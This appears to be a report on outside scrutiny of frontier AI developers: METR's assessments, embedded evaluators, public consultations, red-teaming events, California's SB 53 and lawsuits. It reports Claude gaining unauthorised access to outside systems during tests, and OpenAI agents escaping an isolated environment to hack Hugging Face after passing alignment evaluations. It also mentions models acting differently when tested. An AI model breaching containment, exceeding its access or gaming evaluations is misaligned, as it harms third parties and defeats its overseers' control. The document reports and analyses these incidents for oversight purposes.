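METR's most ambitious assessment examined the speed of AI research. If AI helps companies build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

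METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could report that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers make faster progress.

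The remaining evidence leaves room for doubt. An index of test scores suggests that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff had seen stronger evidence, but readers have to take their word for it.

On the same day, 5 November, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which criticised how the August report had described the speed-up. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and confidential versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, it put its central estimate just below two and said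 this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR used figures in the confidential version of Anthropic's report to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement, "less than two", matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. Someone with only the public report could not have discovered either fact. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

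### Did METR change what Anthropic said or did?

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, five days after METR published this, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement was in an amended version of the filing it had to make before selling shares to the public.

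The timing suggests that METR had some influence. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate on the day it came out, so investors could have read it before the new filing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

But Anthropic said it based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this, because the threshold applies to an expected speed-up as well as an observed one. Anthropic also had the underlying data before METR did, and in August it had privately thought the true figure might exceed two. METR probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying that it had not yet reached the threshold, especially to investors, whom it is illegal to mislead. But Anthropic might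 well have made the same announcement without METR, perhaps a little later.

The evidence is clearer that an earlier request for files had an effect. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

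This is good evidence that outside review influenced testing, because Anthropic itself describes how it found the missing transcripts. The company noticed the gap because it had to prepare its files for somebody else, and METR had not pointed out any mistake.

### METR's dependence on good relations

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could do this on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to stop.

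None of the four companies had the right to approve the report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore cannot know whether a company withdrew over an embarrassing finding. Companies could also redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions.

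METR openly says that its need for good working relationships affected the report. This was one reason it let companies withdraw silently, and it made METR slower to push back on redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good editing. But an evaluator that expects to need a company's cooperation again has a reason to hold criticism to a higher standard than praise.

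*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it cannot be. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models. Its recent funding included $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges admits to having no proof that Coefficient Giving's money was meant for METR.

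Anthropic's ability to end METR's access is more worrying than the funding, because METR has described how such dependence affects its work. METR has still seriously criticized Anthropic, calling its evidence inadequate and its public description of the risk misleadingly low. However, in its May, October and November reviews, METR ultimately agreed that the risk was low or very low. That may be because the risk was low, but outsiders cannot easily check because much of the evidence is confidential.

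### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators kept at a distance from developers, as critics might prefer, could not test the most important claims. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before its release, when the developer may already have been using it internally for a long time. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which nobody can learn from the model alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

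Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the reviews of Anthropic support it. The DeepMind reviewers found faults in an argument by reading it closely. METR's staff could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally, and close reading alone would not have revealed that difference.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both now agreed to let embedded evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's staff had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the terms in more detail. A month later came OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is one of four, so the OpenAI column relies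 partly on its terms:

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people from METR; Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, data and other resources that OpenAI selects for each assessment |
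| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
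| What evaluators can say about limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions, or a refusal to confirm what staff said, affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms for outside reviewers are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the company's own alignment tests. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

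OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot does not keep Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and hopes OpenAI will expand their access.

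Under the rule on staff conversations, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system often fails and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could not repeat the claim publicly unless it found other evidence. It could still say publicly that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

Anthropic's written terms look better, but they are new. METR began its study of research speed two months before the company announced them, and in that study Anthropic could redact any confidential information. Later assessments will show whether the narrower redaction categories let the public see more.

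A separate problem is that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself said it would be better for the money to come from a shared fund or the government.

### What expert review cannot supply

None of these arrangements lets the public challenge a safety claim. The DeepMind reviewers worked independently, but DeepMind did not have to answer them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their embedded evaluators and agree on the terms with them. The evaluators can publish criticism, but the public cannot require them to investigate a concern or the company to respond to it.

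The nuclear intervenors of 1972 could read internal documents and cross-examine the government's experts, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can question METR's evaluators this way about the evidence Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could at least get the full METR report to elected politicians.

Expert review also leaves open how much risk people should have to accept. In a separate paper, DeepMind had written that deciding which harms are severe "is the purview of society". But its safety case did not define severe harm, so the six reviewers had to define it themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based this definition on published research and said so, but they had no more authority than DeepMind to set it for everyone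 else.

METR faces the same difficulty when it agrees that a risk is "low". It can check whether Anthropic's evidence supports that description, but it has no special standing to decide whether a low risk of catastrophe is acceptable to people who did not choose it, or whether the benefits of building the models justify it.

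## Courts, complaints and company-run consultations on frontier AI

People who want to object directly, rather than rely on reviewers such as METR, have few ways to do so. Developers have sometimes consulted the public about how models should behave. New laws require developers to publish some of their safety plans, and campaigners have accused several companies of breaking those plans. Since June 2026, states and nonprofits have also sued developers over safety. By early December, the consultations had changed a few of the companies' rules for their models, and the states' lawsuits were still at an early stage.

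### Consultations run by developers

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a set of principles for how they should behave. In 2023 it worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to let about 1,000 American adults help draft one. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained a model on them. About half of these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own.

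*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

Anthropic did not release that model. But when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said in the documentation that it had added a principle about respecting disability rights, taken from the experiment. Because Anthropic named the source of the change, this is good evidence that the consultation affected how it trained a released model. It is hard to tell how much one principle affected Claude's answers. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

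In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input, and said from the start that the results would not bind it. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. In January 2024 it announced a new team to build on the work. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, its own rules for that behavior. The respondents mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others.

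Meta's community forums were closer to the Danish consensus conferences. For one in October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots online. They talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. In 2024 Meta held another forum, this time on AI agents, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The published results show how opinions shifted, but not what Meta did in response.

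None of these consultations addressed whether a particular model was safe enough to release, and there is no good evidence that any of them changed a release decision. The companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Consultations can still be useful for questions about values, such as how a chatbot should treat disabled people.

### Volunteers who try to make models misbehave

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people red-teamed language models from eight companies. They had 50 minutes each and produced more than 17,000 conversations. Some tried to extract a hidden credit card number, and others tried to get a model to state falsehoods.

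The participants did not know whose model they were attacking, and the organisers left the companies' names out of the published results. Someone who found a weakness therefore could not easily check whether the company responsible had fixed it.

Critics worry that such events give companies free labour. If each person at DEF CON had a single session, they did nearly 1,900 hours of testing in total, almost all of it unpaid. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warned of "participation-washing", in which a company involves people to make its system look more legitimate without giving them any control. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found little agreement about what red-teaming should cover or what should follow from it, and warned that it could become "security theater".

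Companies can address part of the labour objection by paying participants. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack filters designed to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four got through all eight levels and shared $55,000, while the rest were paid nothing. Anthropic used filters of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 that May, though it is unclear which improvements, if any, came from the participants' work.

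The volunteers' successful attacks were rebutting defeaters, meaning direct evidence against a safety claim. Outsiders can clearly supply this kind of evidence, and the company has a reason to want it. But a volunteer who thinks the company is testing for the wrong harms has no way to raise that objection. A few events have tried to provide one. In February 2024, organisers in Tulsa, Oklahoma, held an event that combined attacks on models with discussion of how people might use them in important areas of black life.

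### What the law makes developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. The European Union's rules also cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

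| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the public can see | Safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | A summary of the training data; in some cases, summaries of safety documents |
| What goes only to officials | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Full safety reports and reports of serious incidents |
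| Who can impose or seek fines | The attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that members of the public can also submit reports. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Someone who reports an incident has no right to an answer, but if an employee reports a violation through a developer's internal channel, the company must provide monthly updates on its investigation (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

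Members of the public cannot sue under SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and nobody can compel one to act. In Europe, anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, but the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can lodge a formal complaint with the Commission's AI Office, but the people who use those products have no equivalent right.

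These laws let the companies decide most of the substance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the more demanding American bills had failed, while those resembling existing industry practice had become law. SB 53 is a little like California's rules for driverless taxis, which required a complete and reasonable plan but set no minimum standard for driving.

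The law also defines harm narrowly. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a catastrophic risk means an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Separate harms to individual chatbot users fall outside that definition, so families and states have had to use other laws.

### Accusations that developers broke their own rules

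In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, the first prominent accusation under that law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

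OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence, so it had relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release. The criticism is fair even if OpenAI's reading was correct, because a company can easily interpret a vague promise in its own favour once a product is ready.

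The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about the Midas Project's work, Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had promised to put each new model in one of three tiers for each risk. OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its major releases since May, including its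 new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed its models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the Midas Project said the older framework does not assess loss of control. Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the public documents. Their absence does not prove that OpenAI skipped the assessments, because it could have done them without publishing the results. Only the company or an investigator with access to its files could confirm whether it did them.

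Neither accusation is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53. The maximum fine would matter little to OpenAI, which Gallagher says was valued at $730 billion.

Gallagher also describes disputes with three other developers:

- In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
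- In February 2026 Google released an upgraded version of its Gemini 3 "Deep Think" mode that scored more than twice as high on a reasoning test as Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google pointed to those for the older model and said that it had also done further checks.
- Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with SB 53, so its more detailed policy was not legally binding. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

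Anthropic's case shows a weakness in the law, which lets campaigners accuse a company of breaking a promise but gives them no similar way to object when the company makes a weaker promise or withdraws one. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended letting companies decide what to promise, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical details, but wants an independent expert body to write them, as one does for accounting rules.

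### Lawsuits over safety claims

Several of the 2026 lawsuits draw on an accident in July of that year. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, so the main dispute is whether it had taken reasonable care and told the truth about its precautions.

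| Lawsuit | Claim in dispute | What the plaintiffs want | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI, June | ChatGPT is safe | An order to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, and limits on the use of children's data | Filed |
| Eight states against OpenAI, October | ChatGPT is safe, including for children, and reliable | Strong safeguards, especially for young users | Filed in eight state courts |
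| Four nonprofits against five developers, November | Companies can keep building more advanced AI without unacceptable danger | A freeze on development of the most advanced models | Filed |
| California against OpenAI, November | OpenAI tests its models in secure, closely monitored environments | Civil penalties, and an order to stop unsafe testing | Filed |

The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately on 14 October but share lawyers and long passages of text. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI had learned of these dangers from its own staff.

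OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

Consumer protection law fits this kind of challenge because it prohibits misleading statements. If the states can show that OpenAI's assurances misled people, they do not have to establish how safe a chatbot should be. But a company that lost could respond by promising less without changing its product.

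Iowa also sued over the testing of agents. In August its attorney general had sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

California made this the centre of its own case on 16 November. According to the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests.

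In safety-case terms, the state is attacking a claim about containment with both rebutting and undermining defeaters. If the state's allegations are true, the escape shows that the environment was not secure, and the missed signs cast doubt on the monitoring that was supposed to show whether it was. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

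The state based its case on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than SB 53, even though it accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. It did so possibly because SB 53 provides for fines, whereas the state wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models.

A lawsuit may also reveal information that the public cannot otherwise get. The attorney general says OpenAI answered earlier subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the case proceeds, the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. The nuclear intervenors used similar powers to expose disagreements among the government's experts. A settlement could end the case before much of this evidence becomes public.

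### The nonprofits' attempt to freeze development

The lawsuit of 12 November is much broader. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The practices they want a court to declare unlawful include developing AI that improves itself and AI with superhuman intelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). No company had filed a response by 13 November.

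Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on AI companies' own statements about how large the risk is, whereas most challengers argue that a company has understated a risk. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent such harm.

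A judge could accept that these statements are sincere and still find no breach of the law. An executive's estimate is weak evidence of the true risk, and the plaintiffs must show that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair now.

The nonprofits may also have trouble with standing. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 California's supreme court held that an organisation could meet this test if it had diverted staff time to deal with a threat to its mission. That ruling should help them, but a judge may doubt that it extends to a freeze on an entire field of research. The attorney general does not have to show such a loss.

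### Has legal pressure changed any products?

Companies sometimes change a product before a court rules. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. On the same day the company said it would introduce parental controls, which it launched the next month. The lawsuit probably sped up their release, though OpenAI may already have been working on them.

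Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, provides better evidence, although its owner is not usually counted as a frontier developer. After families sued over harm to children, the company announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. This evidence is better because the company made a technical decision to restrict who could use the product, ended a use it had previously allowed, and cited outside pressure as a reason. The lawsuits very likely contributed to that pressure, but the company did not credit them directly.

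Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that other chatbot companies had begun to change their practices in case they were investigated. These examples concern harm to identifiable users. Nobody has yet shown that a lawsuit changed a frontier developer's threshold for catastrophic risk or stopped it from releasing a model.

### Federal investigators and legislative hearings

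The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. The FTC has not announced any findings or asked a court for a remedy. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models.

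Legislators can also force people to testify. On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of New York's City Council were called to a hearing on a package of AI bills. The council subpoenaed two former researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had earlier got "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations". If he is right, this undermines any safety case that relies on similar tests, because it gives a reason to doubt that good scores show a system is safe.

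OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also testified, but could not tell the council how large the risk of losing control was. Council members could press them on this in public, but the hearing was meant to help the council decide on its bills. It did not oblige any company to change a model or revise a safety case.

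## What the cases share and how public challenge fails

The table compares twelve cases in which people outside a government body, research team or company tried to influence its decisions about a technology. Some were consultations rather than public challenges, because nobody had to respond to what the participants said.

| Decision at stake | Who challenged or took part | Their power | What changed | Evidence that they caused it |
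|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fencing sheep for an experiment in Cumbria, 1980s | Sheep farmers | None | Scientists later gave up the trial | Weak; the fenced sheep lost condition |
| Danish laws on food irradiation, genetic screening and research, late 1980s | Lay panels | Advice to parliament | Parliament set new limits | Weak; nobody traced the laws to the panels |
| GM crops in Britain, 2003–04 | People at public meetings and in discussion groups | A promise of a public response | Possibly the terms for growing GM crops | Weak |
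| Design of NASA's asteroid mission, 2014–15 | 186 members of the public | Advice | NASA chose the design most of them preferred | Weak; NASA had other strong reasons |
| American limits for emergency reactor cooling, 1972–73 | Opponents of nuclear power | They could delay licences, read files and question witnesses | Stricter limits | Moderate |
| American AIDS drug trials, 1987–92 | Patients and activists | Trials needed patients | Wider access to drugs and looser entry rules | Strong on access, moderate on entry rules |
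| Design of Belgium's waste repository, from 1999 | Residents of Dessel and Mol | Their councils could refuse the repository | An inspection space under the waste | Strong |
| SPICE balloon test, 2011–12 | Campaigners and workshop participants | Petitions and advice | A delay, then cancellation | Weak |
| Harvard's balloon flight in Sweden, 2021 | The Saami Council and environmental groups | An appeal to an advisory committee | The researchers suspended the flight | Fairly strong |
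| Driverless taxis in San Francisco, 2023 | City agencies | A right to object | No limits on the taxis, but work began on better data | Strong on data |
| Principles for training Claude, 2023–24 | About 1,000 Americans | Advice | One new principle, on disability rights | Strong, but the change was small |
| Teenagers' use of Character.AI, 2025 | Families | Lawsuits | The company ended open-ended chats for under-18s | Moderate |

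### What the successful challengers had

The clearest successes came where challengers could withhold something the decision-maker needed. Researchers could not test AIDS drugs without patients, and the Belgian waste agency could not build without a municipality's consent. The nuclear intervenors could not stop reactors from opening, but they could delay one licence after another, which gave the AEC a reason to bargain.

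San Francisco had expertise, emergency records and a right to object, but not this kind of leverage. The commission could approve the taxis without the city's cooperation, and it imposed none of the limits the city wanted. This is only one case, and leverage is easier to recognise in hindsight.

People without leverage have sometimes had influence when the other side had little to lose by giving way. The Saami Council could not forbid the Harvard flight, but giving way only required the researchers to suspend an equipment test. Anthropic adopted one principle from its consultation and kept control of the rest.

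Acting early also helped, but some early challenges failed. Belgian residents started work before the waste agency had a detailed design, and the Saami Council wrote while the flight was still under review. Among the failures, Britain held its public debate before deciding about GM crops, and San Francisco objected before California's commission voted.

Access to evidence mattered most to people who were disputing facts. The intervenors used internal documents to show that the government's own experts disagreed. San Francisco had only redacted reports and could not work out from them how often the taxis failed. The Saami Council needed no confidential data because it objected to the purpose of the research.

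Expertise, money and formal standing each helped some challengers, but none guaranteed success. Belgian residents could pay a hydrogeologist, while AIDS activists mostly taught themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists had both expertise and standing in the Pilgrim case, yet the licensing board heard evidence on only one of its objections. A duty to respond was not enough either. The British government promised a public response to the GM debate, but it still decided on each crop according to its scientific trials.

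The intervenors and the AIDS activists also had allies on the other side. Scientists at Oak Ridge doubted the AEC's temperature limit before the hearing, and government statisticians already wanted looser rules for drug trials. Such allies make a challenge more likely to succeed, but they make it harder to tell how much the outsiders contributed.

### What studies of many decisions found

Support from inside also mattered in the largest study of what happens to citizens' proposals. Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, followed 571 proposals from 39 participation exercises that Spanish municipalities ran between 2007 and 2011. They took up to 20 proposals at random from each exercise and used documents and 162 interviews to find out what the councils had done. By 2014 the councils had fully carried out 35% of the proposals. They had changed or only partly carried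 out about half of the rest, and had rejected or never acted on the other half.

The researchers then estimated how much each feature of a proposal, or of the exercise that produced it, affected its chance of success, allowing for the other features:

| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full support from both governing politicians and the officials responsible | 46% | 17% |
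| The proposal challenged existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| The proposal came from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend a set sum | 51% | 30% |

Proposals also did better when they were cheap or had outside funding, and when they came from exercises with trained facilitators, good information and outside experts. The municipality's wealth, size and experience of public participation made no detectable difference.

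Participatory budgeting may do well because the council has already set aside the money, and residents often check how it is spent. This is the nearest thing in the study to the leverage that AIDS patients and Belgian municipalities had. But many proposals were small, such as paving part of a road. Contesting a safety case is more likely to be expensive and to go against what the decision-maker wants, and both made success less likely in Spain.

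For environmental decisions, the best evidence comes from a research group that includes Jens Newig of Leuphana University in Germany. Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, used published case studies of 303 decisions in 23 democracies, nearly all of them local or regional. Three researchers read each case and rated the decision from −4, the worst possible for the environment, to +4, the best possible, with zero meaning no change from what would have happened anyway. The team then compared these ratings with who had taken part, how thoroughly they had discussed the problem and how much power they had.

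Thorough discussion had the strongest link to environmental protection of any feature of participation. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the cases typically differed) in how thorough the discussion was went with an environmental protection rating 0.31 points higher. For problems that last for decades, such as nuclear waste, the rating was 0.53 points higher. Including citizens in the process made no detectable difference by itself. Giving participants more power went with a rating 0.18 points higher, but the true effect could be close to zero.

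Newig, Jager and colleagues found that how much participants learned did not significantly affect environmental results once they accounted for the process and its setting. This gives little support to the idea that participation works mainly by educating people.

These studies measure how well a decision protected the environment, not whether the public changed it. Rose and colleagues also rated decisions as written, without checking whether anyone carried them out.

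Reviews of citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen at random, report mixed results. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, concludes that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy so far. It suggests that governments may have trouble fitting the recommendations into their usual policymaking. Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, reviewed 121 articles and studied panels in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden. They stress the need for strong political commitment.

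People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, which draws on 66 studies from 24 countries, is more hopeful and reports that assemblies can get around political deadlock. Both views may be right, since an assembly can sometimes do this even if most have little effect. People Powered also reports consistent evidence that people who merely hear about an assembly come to trust government more. But van der Does and Jacquet, in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, reviewed 60 earlier studies and judged the evidence for most such wider effects tentative.

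### Why it is easy to overcount successes

Famous successes are easier to find than failures. Researchers for the Scottish Government's *Public participation in policymaking* asked each interviewee for an example of particularly influential participation, and some named well-known cases abroad, such as Ireland's citizens' assemblies and Brazil's participatory budgets. Asking for such examples is a good way to learn how participation succeeds, but not how often. Failures also leave fewer records. Font and colleagues think they probably missed some of the worst-run exercises because nobody had documented them. Historians and sociologists had more reason to write about the nuclear hearings and AIDS activism because both had visible results.

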